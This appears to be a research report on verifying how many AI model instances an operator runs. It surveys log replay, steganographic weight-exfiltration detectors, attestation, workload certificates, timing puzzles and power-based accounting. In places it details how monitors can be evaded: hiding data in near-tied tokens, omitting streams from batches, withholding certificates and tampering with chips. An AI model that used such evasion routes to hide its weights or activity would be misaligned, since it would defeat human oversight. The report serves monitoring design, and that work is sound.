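Part of the variation between runs is deliberate, because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The random numbers come from a starting value called the seed, so the verifier can repeat the draw if the operator logs the seed.

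The rest comes from rounding. Chips keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the sum. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model adds up billions of products for each token, in an order that depends on the chip's design, the software version and the batch size.

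The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't affect which token the model picks. But when two tokens are almost tied, they can change the choice, and the model then continues from a different text. A verifier can keep one changed token from affecting the rest by feeding in the logged tokens and checking, at each position, which token the model would have picked next. This is also faster than regenerating the text, because the chips can process all of it at once instead of token by token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) reports a typical speedup of three to ten times.

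Honest servers produce many mismatches when their responses are replayed. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, ran 250 ordinary prompts through each of four open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and replayed the responses with the same seed. Between 0.4% and 1.75% of the tokens differed. Because a response has hundreds of tokens, 41% to 87% of the responses contained at least one mismatch. If a verifier failed every response with a mismatch, a sample of ten responses from an honest operator would almost always include a failure.

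### Tolerating small differences

One answer is to measure how much honest re-runs differ and flag only larger differences. Rinberg and colleagues developed such a test in November 2025 to stop a thief who controls a company's server from smuggling out the model's weights in the word choices of ordinary responses. The test fixes the seed and scores each token by how plausible it is that rounding alone changed it from the token the seed prescribes. They tried it on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief who wanted to stay undetected could use less than 0.5% of the responses' capacity to carry data, which would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

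The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as 10^-2 in the abstract but as 10^-2 % in the list of contributions. In an audit that runs 300 checks on an honest actor, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 95% if the rate is 1% and about 3% if it is 0.01%.

A verifier that keeps checking for years has a further problem, because even a small false-alarm rate will eventually condemn an honest operator. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues proposed a solution in October 2026. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and, after each response, multiplies it by

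1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the response contains a mismatch too wide for a near-tie to explain, and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain such a mismatch, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets using only earlier responses. For an honest server the multiplier averages at most 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding 200. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200, and with an allowance for errors in q, the chance of ever accusing an honest server is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. In practice the monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for what counts as too wide.

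Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 sequences of 250 responses for each model, all resampled from the same 250 responses. It never flagged an honest server. When the attacker did not know the seed, it raised the alarm in every sequence, typically after 6 to 14 responses. An attacker who knew the seed could limit the tampering to near-ties, and detection then depended on the model. For Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught every sequence in which the attacker hid 0.026 bits of data per token, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none at 0.030 bits. They also re-tested the rule from Rinberg and colleagues, raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. The rule flagged the honest server in 98% to 100% of sequences and missed every attack by someone without the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine tokens into an alarm, so this counts against the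 simplest way of using their scores more than against the scores themselves.

Hidden data matters to a count because undeclared instances are of little use if their work cannot leave a monitored building. An operator knows its own seeds, so the relevant result is the one for the harder case, 0.03 bits a token. At that rate, the illustrative operator's 150 million tokens a second could carry 4.5 million hidden bits a second, roughly enough for the full text of 6,600 other streams, or 0.2% of the declared number. Agents that sent out only their conclusions would need much less capacity.

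The 1% guarantee also depends on calibration during a period when the server is known to be honest, with the same prompts, model, chips and software that will be used later. A company defending itself against thieves can arrange this, but a verifier facing a rival state would struggle to find such a period and would have to recalibrate after software changes.

### Reproducing the result exactly

The bit-exact paper, from June 2026, reproduces the rounding instead. Cankaya ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families on rented Nvidia chips, using unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another widely used program for running models. Repeated runs almost always agreed to the last bit as long as the set-up stayed the same, even on different physical chips of the same type. The exceptions were some models stored as low-precision whole numbers, including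 Kimi K2 Thinking, because the software let parallel threads add to one total in whatever order they finished. Using a different routine for one such model, Qwen3 8B, made its results repeatable.

To repeat a computation exactly, a verifier needs to know the type of chip, the exact weights in the format used, how the software split the model across chips, the version of every piece of software (with any custom code), and the batch size at each pass. Only the batch size changes while the server is running. The operator does not have to store the billions of intermediate results, because a hash of one result near the end of the calculation is enough to check everything that led to it.

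The verifier does not need the same chips to re-run a sample. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding decision of the Nvidia hardware, and tested it on the small model Qwen3-4B. For one of the model's two main building blocks, the emulator matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100 on every value. For the other, attention, it matched all 71 million values on a text of 4,000 tokens. But Cankaya showed a match for the complete model only on the A100. The emulator also does not always match some routines in Nvidia's standard library. On the H100, 38% of the values in one step were wrong for a text of 100 tokens, although the errors disappeared for the longer texts that Cankaya tried.

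The emulator does not yet cover chips from other manufacturers or mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only part of their weights and include most leading models. Cankaya expects that it can be extended to both. Repeated runs of several mixture-of-experts models were identical to the last bit, which suggests that their rounding is at least predictable. The emulator is slow, and Cankaya expects it to increase the compute needed for each re-run at least tenfold, which is tolerable because only a random sample of the log is re-run.

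### Wrong models and extra streams

An operator that runs a smaller or more compressed model than it declares can fit more instances on its chips, while the log shows the chips fully occupied by the declared model. Re-running samples of the log catches this well, because any numerical difference in the weights will almost certainly change the result of an exact reproduction. Statistical tests do nearly as well against compression. Rinberg and colleagues describe one such test, DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues developed in parallel. It compares logged tokens with a trusted run that uses the same seed. With 300 output tokens, it could distinguish a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly. A variant that also records compressed snapshots of the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens.

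A completely different model should stand out more than a 4-bit copy, which behaves much like the original. A slight change to the declared weights could be harder to detect, because it may alter the results by less than the rounding does. Records of the internal calculations are not enough without the seed. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an operator could produce a text by some other means and then calculate matching records from the declared model.

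Extra streams are much harder to detect than a wrong model. Cankaya compared the effect of false statements with the effect of re-running the work on a different type of chip. Confusing two 4-bit formats changed the results 21 to 27 times as much as changing the chip did. A wrong batch size changed them only 1.03 to 1.08 times as much, which makes it undetectable. A verifier who re-runs the log on whatever chips are available and tolerates small differences could therefore confirm the model but learn nothing about how many streams were running beside the sampled one.

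Exact reproduction could reveal this. If the log lists 50 streams on a server at some moment and the re-run matches only with a batch of 64, the operator has left out 14 streams. So re-running can expose omitted work in one case, when the undeclared streams shared a batch with declared ones. This has several limits:

- Neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes give identical results. This became rarer as texts grew longer, which helps with agents. But while the chips are reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size leaves no trace at all.
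- Processing the whole logged text at once does not reveal the batch size during writing, even on the same type of chip. The verifier has to repeat the writing token by token and gives up the three- to tenfold saving.
- Some software gives the same results at every batch size. DeepSeek uses such software for its V4 models. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could oblige operators to use software whose results do depend on the quantity that the verifier wants to check.
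- Undeclared streams that run in batches of their own, or on other chips, do not affect the declared results.

### What exact records cost the operator

One objection to exact re-runs is that operators would have to freeze all their software, which would be too great a burden for ordinary users of AI chips. Earlier attempts suggest that the burden is heavy. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, wrote routines whose results do not depend on the batch size, and Cankaya estimates that they reduce output by about 20%, which for the illustrative operator is the work of 20,000 chips. DeepSeek claims that its own routines reduce output very little.

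The bit-exact result removes most of this burden, because operators can keep their usual software and change it whenever they like, as long as they record what they used. They must still keep every old version available for audits, including custom code they may regard as a trade secret, and avoid routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Somebody also has to extend the emulator to each new type of chip and library. The paper does not estimate how much this would cost a university or a small company, which may rent its chips by the hour and know little about how the provider has set them up. An agreement could exempt such users, and Baker and colleagues consider only operators with thousands of chips. Large AI companies can probably afford the expense, and secrecy is the bigger obstacle for them.

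### A cluster that both sides can trust

Re-running a log entry requires the model's weights and the customer's conversation. The operator will not send these to a rival, and the verifier has no reason to trust a re-run on the operator's machines. The re-runs could instead happen on small clusters that both sides can physically secure, which Baker and colleagues list among the infrastructure that states have yet to build.

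Cankaya doubts that two rival states could ever agree to trust the same complex chip, noting that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The draft therefore proposes at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, each from a different supply chain. All of them sit inside the operator's building, connected to the outside only by a few controlled links. Each cluster receives the same entry, checks it against the hash and re-runs it. The clusters release a result only if all their results match, and by default they release only a confirmation or the hashes of suspicious entries. The re-runs must be exactly reproducible, because machines of different design would otherwise round differently and block honest results.

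The fast chips that re-run the samples don't have to be trustworthy. A small, simple device gives them the logged input but not the logged output, then compares their output with the logged one. A tampered chip can't produce a matching output without doing the computation, because it never receives the logged one.

Secrets could still leak, because a machine that deliberately reports a fault can send one bit to the verifier each time. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many faults to accept. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter, since the machines handle weights and customer data. The operator also has to keep customers' conversations, or be able to regenerate them, for as long as the verifier may ask for them, which may conflict with promises to delete them.

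Cankaya designed the system to check which models run and what people use them for. Counting instances would require less disclosure. The verifier could pick a random moment and a group of servers, then ask for every log entry open on those servers at that moment. The clusters could compare the entries with the batch sizes and release a single number. But this would cover only servers whose traffic the verifier already monitors. The system is also still a design, and how to install and power the equipment securely remains unresolved.

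Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could eventually make the trusted clusters unnecessary. Rinberg and colleagues consider them too slow for routine use, but Cankaya argues that they may be fast enough for checking samples. An Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. At that speed, an operator with 200,000 chips could use 100 of them for proofs and show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of its requests broke the rules. However, these proofs use whole-number arithmetic and cannot yet exactly reproduce the rounding of a real server. They also cover only the requests in the log, so they are no better than re-running at finding instances that the operator left out.

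## Reports from security hardware in or beside the chip

If the chips kept the log themselves, the operator would find it harder to omit instances. Nvidia's data-centre chips can already prove to a remote computer that they are genuine and run approved software, a process called attestation. These reports don't include a count of instances, but several research groups have built or designed components that could provide one.

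### How a chip proves what it is

Attestation depends on digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge it. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, and *EnclaveX* (2026), which presents a platform built on it, describe how the H100 does this:

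1. At manufacture, Nvidia fuses a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for it. The certificate leads back to Nvidia's own root certificate.
2. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot lets only approved firmware run. Firmware is the low-level software that controls the chip.
3. The chip mixes its fused secret with hashes of the firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key, and uses the first key to sign a certificate for the second.
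4. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, two from the chip and three from its driver. It checks the signatures up to Nvidia's root and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
5. The chip sends a report signed with the attestation key. The report identifies the driver and firmware versions and lists hashes of the chip's software and settings.
6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions and compares them with the report. If every value matches, it assumes that the chip is in the expected state.

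Everything rests on the fused key staying secret, since anyone who extracted it could sign reports for a chip that does not exist.

The program that manages the model runs on the host computer's main processor, and the chip's report does not cover it. Recent Intel and AMD processors can attest to that program separately. They run it in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains that the H100 can join such an environment if the host processor supports it.

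A large model needs several chips, so protecting a single chip would be of little use. In April, Ansari's review of how close 20 proposed mechanisms are to working, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), still called the lack of multi-chip support the central limitation. B200-generation systems now have encrypted links between chips and a single check that covers the host and the chips together, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

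### What a count needs beyond these reports

A chip's report establishes its identity, its firmware and driver versions, and whether confidential mode is on. The host's report adds the software that the host loaded at launch. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Nvidia employees, describes attestation of AI chips as a check at loading time that guarantees nothing about what happens afterwards. A chip would return the same report whether it was serving no one or the 504 streams in SemiAnalysis' slowest test.

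The easiest thing to add is the identity of the model. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source serving program that runs in a trusted execution environment, hashes the weights it has loaded and includes the hash in the attested evidence. The verifier can read the source code to see how the program produces the hash, but never sees the weights. In the similarly named *Attestable Audits* (2025), the protected program compresses the model itself and signs the hashes of both versions, so the verifier can trace the compressed model to the original. If every server reported this way, adding up the reports would give the number of copies of the weights, which is the first candidate unit for a count.

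Signed records can also cover individual responses. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the hardware signs a statement linking a model's hash and a particular input to a particular output. Such a statement could replace much of the re-running described in the previous section, if the verifier trusts the hardware.

Work on token counts comes mostly from billing disputes. Companies that sell reasoning models charge for long chains of hidden text that customers see only in summary. *Token Inflation* (2026) examines how outsiders audit these charges and concludes that a check independent of the provider has to tie the token count to trusted execution. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a system in which the provider signs a receipt for every call and an auditor matches receipts to charges one by one. In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted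 frauds, and the system added at most about 80 milliseconds of processing to a request, which is less than 0.2% of the 43-second requests in the earlier example. The guarantee holds only if the evidence behind the receipts is authentic.

Checking a token bill is easier than checking a count of instances, because when a dishonest seller inflates the number of tokens, the buyer has its own record of calls and a reason to complain. An operator under a cap would understate its count, and agents that work inside the company, like Anthropic's 30,000, have no customer who would notice.

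The number of streams would have to come from the scheduling software, which already tracks open requests and the size of each batch. An attested server could sign those figures every few seconds. Grouping streams into agents would again require labels on the requests. The table lists possible sources for each fact.

| Fact | In Nvidia's report today? | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity, firmware, mode | Yes | The chip itself |
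| Model loaded | No | Serving program that hashes the weights |
| Tokens processed | No | Signed receipt for each request |
| Streams open at a given moment | No | Scheduler that signs its batch sizes |
| Agent behind each stream | No | Attested agent software that labels its requests |
| Other work done on the same chip | No | System software that the operator cannot remove |

### Certificates for every job

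The last row matters most for a cap, because an operator could run an attested server for its declared streams and load different software for the rest. Baker and colleagues designed "hardware-backed workload certificates" to prevent this, with AI models and training data in mind. The design assumes secure boot that the operator cannot switch off without leaving a trace, so that approved system software is always present underneath whatever the operator runs.

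When the operator loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and the users' data will be. The system software compares this declaration with the code and data as the job runs, because an operator could disguise one model's weights as some other kind of data. The software then signs a certificate, and can also sign a log that the verifier later analyses on a trusted cluster. If a cap exempted small models, the same software could check the model's size.

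An operator might simply withhold some certificates. Baker and colleagues suggest four ways to notice:

- The chip keeps a running total of its certificates in storage that only the approved software can change. If the signed total is 1,200 and the operator has handed over 1,190, ten are missing.
- The chip holds its certificates in ordinary memory and proves that it has had power without a break, for instance by returning a password that the verifier sent when it started.
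- Each certificate records the chip-hours used, and the verifier checks that they add up to all the hours the chips were available.
- The chip slows down unless it regularly receives confirmation that the verifier has its certificates.

A certificate for a server that ran all month would still not include the number of instances. The software would have to add the number of tokens processed and the total time that streams were open to the certificate, so that the verifier could calculate the average number of streams with the formula in the previous section. If the chip measured the time, the verifier would not need to check logged durations separately, but the chip's clock would need protection. Baker and colleagues note that recorded times are reliable only if the verifier can detect chips running faster than their rated speed.

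Checking the declaration is the unsolved part. The system software runs below the serving program, where it has access to blocks of memory and long runs of multiplications, and a conversation is one row in a batch. To check the declaration, it would have to identify which blocks belong to which stream, even if the operator has arranged them to be confusing. Requiring everyone to use one approved serving program would avoid this, since the program could report its own batches. But large companies write their own serving software to get more out of their chips, and would probably resist giving it up.

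Lindenmeier and colleagues have built a prototype that comes closer to monitoring the work itself. It records every program the host launches on the chip, along with settings such as the number of threads, and compares the launches with a list of permitted ones. For now it runs on a small Nvidia board for robots. It also assumes that the operating system and drivers are trustworthy, because it is meant to protect an operator from intruders. A verifier would have to control that software before using the records to check the operator.

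Even complete certificates cover only the chips that produce them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say that monitoring all copies of a deployed model is difficult for this reason. They suggest securing the weights so that they cannot leave a particular data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. This works against thieves, but an operator that wants to evade a cap already holds the weights, so the verifier would need its own control over what leaves the data centre.

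### Counters and licences that expire

A simpler option is to count arithmetic operations instead of instances. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power, which engineers use to find faults and tune performance. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest way to meter a chip but the weakest against an operator that wants to cheat, because firmware can access them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever controls the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters.

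A trustworthy meter would lower the ceiling calculated earlier from the chips alone. Replacing the assumed full utilisation with the true 30% would cut the illustrative operator's ceiling from 50 million instances to 15 million. That is still four times the real 3.75 million, because the meter does not measure the model's size or the streams' speed.

Other designs connect the meter to a licence. In a proposal by James Petrie that Ansari describes, the chip contains thousands of small security blocks, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disables a piece of essential circuitry until it receives a new signed licence. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Ansari thinks that may be too few transistors per block once designers add protection against physical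 attack. Another scheme, from RAND, would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence runs out. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by licence.

Licensing arithmetic would be a blunt way to cap instances. Suppose a regulator wanted to hold the illustrative operator to its present 3.75 million instances and assumed the small model and slow streams that give the highest count. The regulator would have to cut the operator's allowance to a quarter of its current use. Because the operator actually runs a larger model at twice the speed, it could then run only about 940,000 instances. The regulator could instead let the operator declare its model and speed, but would then have to check the declaration.

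*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a 2024 workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers, comes close to proposing a count. It lists "instances of deployments that have occurred" among the things that hardware could report, next to the amount of compute used. The phrase refers to occasions on which someone deployed a model, not to the number of copies running. But the report also discusses components that a stream count would need, including counters that only go up, secure meters and on-chip clocks.

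Licences also raise a political problem that meters do not, because whoever issues them can switch off another country's chips. Ansari rates remote disablement as a research problem technically and as speculative politically. One proposal to reduce the political problem is to require several governments to approve each licence. Baker and colleagues mention a milder option, in which the operator's own designated chips issue the licences and the verifier only monitors the requests, so it would know which chips were active but could not stop them.

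### Devices beside the chip

Someone other than the chip's maker could supply the monitoring hardware. Baker and colleagues consider network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Links between chips carry around a terabyte a second over proprietary connections that would be very hard to modify. Links between servers carry about a tenth of that and follow more open standards, but less of the computation is visible there. Even the slower links would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the taps would have to sample or analyse the data as it passed. Researchers do not yet know how to show from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared work.

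Counting streams may require less. At four bytes a token, the illustrative operator's entire output of 150 million tokens a second is only 600 megabytes a second, or 6 kilobytes a second per chip. A tap at the edge of a server could track arriving requests and departing responses to calculate how many requests are open at once. It would miss any agent whose tools and sub-agents all run on the same server, since their messages never cross the edge.

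Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the links between chips. A group of perhaps 128 chips would have fast connections inside and a slow connection to the outside, fast enough for text but too slow for the huge exchanges needed to train a large model. A very slow connection would in principle limit instances too. At 37.5 streams per chip, 128 chips write 4,800 streams, which together need about 770 kilobytes a second. But the connection would limit only the text that leaves the group, not the number of agents working inside it.

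Taps also conflict with confidential computing, which encrypts the links that a tap would read. If the hardware allowed it, the operator could give jointly controlled machines the keys. Alternatively, the two sides could use confidential mode only for occasional tests on a small share of the chips.

The most ambitious device is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) introduce it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a three-part study for ARIA, a British research funding agency. It puts a separate "guarantee processor" and the AI chip in one tamper-proof enclosure. The processor monitors the instructions and data going in and out, signs records of what the chip did, and can enforce agreed rules. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip. *Technical Options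 for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers versions built into new chips or fitted to existing ones, and lighter options that change only firmware or software. One option adapts a server's existing network card.

To count AI instances, the guarantee processor would have to work out from low-level instructions which model ran and for how many streams, as the system software must in Baker and colleagues' design. Its advantage is that two rival states could design it together and keep it simple. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for its security core, so that anyone can inspect them. Ansari cautions that a single processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much speed is lost by passing all of a chip's traffic through it.

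Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still called flexHEGs conceptual, and in April 2026 Ansari placed them among the mechanisms without a working prototype. The lack of a prototype does not refute the estimate, which was for a funded effort, but nothing so far supports it either.

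### Testing a chip without trusting it

All of these designs need some hardware that the verifier trusts. Monfared and colleagues asked what an outsider could learn from a chip when both the chip and its host may give false information. In their method, the outsider sends puzzles at unpredictable times and measures how long the responses take, because a chip that is busy with other work responds late.

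They tried four kinds of puzzle. One makes the chip search for a number whose hash meets a target, one makes it do a long chain of calculations that it cannot run in parallel, and one uses the matrix multiplications that dominate AI work. In the fourth, the verifier fills most of the chip's memory with random data and later demands a hash that depends on all of it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection.

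The memory test gave the clearest result. On an H100 with a 60-gigabyte block, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the host's memory than when it was on the chip, and the two sets of measurements did not overlap. Running Qwen2.5-72B, a model too large to fit beside the block, pushed part of the block off the chip and visibly delayed the answers. The hash puzzle, tested on the older and much smaller Nvidia T4, also took longer to solve when a model was running, and a 9-gigabyte model slowed it more than a 2-gigabyte one.

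The continuous puzzles used extra power, and the hash and sequential puzzles also noticeably reduced the number of tokens the chip could produce. The memory test ran only at random moments up to two minutes apart and used almost no power and barely slowed the chip, but its block occupied three-quarters of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory the whole time.

The memory test is therefore unsuitable for chips doing declared work but quite good for chips that the operator says are idle. The remaining 20 gigabytes can hold two of the 9-gigabyte caches described earlier and almost nothing else. An operator could still split a model over many such chips, but it would run much more slowly. The verifier would at least know that the idle chips could not be secretly running a full-speed service.

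The results are much less informative about the number of instances on a busy chip. Monfared and colleagues varied the size of the competing model but not the number of streams, so a late answer shows that something is running, but not how many copies. They set no formal thresholds, did not measure false-alarm or missed-detection rates, and describe their tests as indicators that cannot prove what ran. Error rates matter at scale because a verifier testing 100,000 chips once a minute on average would make 144 million tests a day. A false-alarm rate of one in a million would then produce 144 false alarms a day for an honest operator.

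The method can also, at best, recognise the type of chip that answered, not the individual chip. Monfared and colleagues accept this because they mainly want to stop operators from passing puzzles to different hardware. But someone counting chips could not tell from this whether the chip that answered is the one the operator declared.

### Who holds the keys

An attestation report is only as trustworthy as the company at the top of the certificate chain. A verifier who accepts Nvidia's root certificate trusts that Nvidia has not issued certificates for fake chips, signed firmware with hidden functions or given its keys to the American government. A European regulator checking an American company might accept that. Under a treaty with the United States, China would have little reason to, and American officials would have as little reason to trust attestation by Huawei.

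Baker and colleagues think a verifier could take over firmware approval from the maker if the maker's keys were revoked and new ones installed. This solves half the problem, since the operator would then have to trust the verifier's firmware on its most valuable machines. The two sides would also have to agree on the correct reference values, perhaps by running the startup process together in a protected environment.

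Even with new keys, a designer working for one side could build a backdoor into the circuits or misstate the chip's speed, which would distort any ceiling calculated from it. Inspectors can check for this by picking chips at random, stripping them layer by layer, scanning each layer under an electron microscope and comparing the result with the published design. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so the process is slow unless the inspectors destroy many chips and scan them in parallel. The scan shows only whether the chip matches the design, so someone must also establish that the design itself is clean.

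Existing security features are also designed for a different threat than cheating on a treaty. Confidential computing assures cloud customers that the cloud company cannot read their data. In a treaty, the party with a motive to cheat owns the chips and can keep them in a laboratory for years. Published research has already broken parts of confidential computing, and Nvidia does not claim that its system protects against advanced physical attacks.

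Ansari argues that breakable hardware can be good enough if cheating costs companies more than complying, and if tampering by states leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear safeguards. In Ansari's view, even a state could not plausibly alter thousands of chips one at a time. The greater danger is a backdoor added in the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run.

The argument about scale is sound for training, which needs thousands of chips working together, but weaker for instances. Based on Nvidia's result on the AA-AgentPerf benchmark, about 520 GB300 chips could run 30,000 coding agents, so a few hundred altered chips could defeat a cap in the tens of thousands. A cap in the millions would be safer, since each additional million agents would take over 17,000 altered chips.

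### Older chips and mixed clusters

Makers can often repair firmware, but they usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after it leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Many older chips and consumer cards have no attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the vendor's system requires data-centre hardware and does not show where a machine is, so location has to be checked separately.

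Old chips are less of a problem for a count than for a ban on training. A verifier could assume that each one runs as many instances as it can support and add that number to the total. The H200 supported 1.4 coding agents per chip on AA-AgentPerf, so 100,000 of them would add only 140,000 agents, while the same number of GB300s would add 5.75 million. Better software might raise the H200's figure, so the verifier would want to add a margin. If the resulting estimate was too high and used up too much of an operator's cap, the operator could fit its old chips with taps or retire them.

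Baker and colleagues point out that in clusters mixing compliant and non-compliant chips, those without the certificate software could exchange data with their neighbours without recording it, or the host could send a compliant chip unlogged instructions. They suggest that each compliant chip should require every other chip to present a certificate signed by the verifier before working with it. Alternatively, the host could list all the chips in the cluster on each certificate, so that an addition or omission would stand out. Encrypted connections or occasional challenges would then show that the cluster had not changed since the check.

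The approved software also has to stay in place between checks. A chip could pass attestation in the morning and restart with other software in the afternoon. Possible safeguards include a firmware update that makes secure boot permanent, a counter that records any time spent running without approved firmware, and attestation requests at random times that require a quick reply. The random requests would not work in a data centre cut off from outside networks.

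### What exists and what needs new chips

Ansari based the ratings on a review of published proposals, not on tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no new science, and "needs research" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. The table adds what each mechanism would contribute to a count and whether it would require new chips.

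| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | New chips? | Contribution to a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Works now | No | Chip-hours for each customer |
| Commercial attestation of chips | Near-term | No, if the chips are recent | Genuine chips with known firmware |
| Attestation of the work itself | Needs research | Probably, if the operator is a hostile state | Model, tokens and perhaps streams |
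| Metering of arithmetic on the chip | Needs research | Yes, unless existing counters are good enough | A tighter ceiling |
| FlexHEG | Needs research | No, for versions fitted to existing chips | Work records that do not rely on the chip's maker |
| Licences that slow or stop a chip | Needs research | Yes, if built into the circuits | Assurance that no records are missing |

New circuits would take the longest to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms and 4 more years for enough of the world's chips to have them, so a programme that began today would finish in 2032 at the earliest. By then, control of the factories that make advanced chips may be less concentrated, which would make it harder for governments to require these mechanisms.

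Cooperating parties could start much sooner. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has already used confidential computing in a pilot of private safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. To support its published agent count, a company could run an inspectable serving program on current Nvidia hardware and have it sign the model's hash, the tokens and the open streams. This would give outsiders good evidence of the number of instances on those servers, but not of the company's total.

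## Checking declarations against power and energy use

Logs and signed reports cover only the work they record. To find out whether the chips did anything else, the verifier needs a measure of their total activity that comes from neither the operator nor the chips. Electricity use is an obvious candidate, because every arithmetic operation uses some electricity and a meter on the supply cable does not depend on the operator's software. The verifier estimates the total work from the meter readings, subtracts the declared work, and treats the remainder as the most the operator could be hiding. Researchers call this compute accounting.

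In 2024 Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of compute accounting as medium and estimated that it would take less than a year. Measurements published since then suggest that electricity use alone puts only a very loose limit on how much work an actor could hide.

### Three ways to account for the work

Baker and colleagues describe three versions of compute accounting, which differ in what the verifier adds up.

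The simplest version counts chip-hours, the unit in which cloud companies bill their customers. Meters on the power units that feed each server show when the chips are active. The verifier then works out how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (rated operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

The illustrative operator's 100,000 chips are active for 2.4 million chip-hours a day. At the true utilisation of 30%, its declared tokens account for all of them. But to a verifier who believes that good software could reach 40%, those tokens would appear to need only 1.8 million chip-hours. The other 600,000 would be enough for 1.25 million hidden instances, although this operator is honest. If the verifier assumed 30% and the operator had secretly reached 40%, it could run 1.25 million hidden instances without leaving any chip-hours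 unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed utilisation on what similar clusters have achieved and helping operators to reach it.

Another version estimates the number of operations directly, by multiplying the energy used by the number of operations the chips do per unit of energy. This is harder to apply to training, because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips did 1.5 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues point out that inference doesn't repeat operations in this way by default, so this version is better suited to counting instances than to checking training.

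The one large exception occurs when a server has deleted an agent's cache, so the chips have to process the whole input again. If that happened to 1% of the requests in SemiAnalysis' recorded coding sessions, the chips would do about twice as much arithmetic. The log would therefore have to record every lost cache, and the verifier would need a way to check those entries.

The last version compares the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared work produces on similar chips that the verifier trusts. Baker and colleagues leave open whether an operator could do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while keeping the same power pattern.

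AI chips also run simulations and other work that produces no tokens, and in the remainder this work would look the same as hidden instances. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could move it to other kinds of chip, or that the two sides could agree on a separate way to check it.

### How much work a power meter can miss

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work the energy method could miss. They assume that the verifier has a perfect meter that no one can forge, and that the declared work really ran. The operator controls everything else. Their starting point is a simple model of a chip's power use:

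power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

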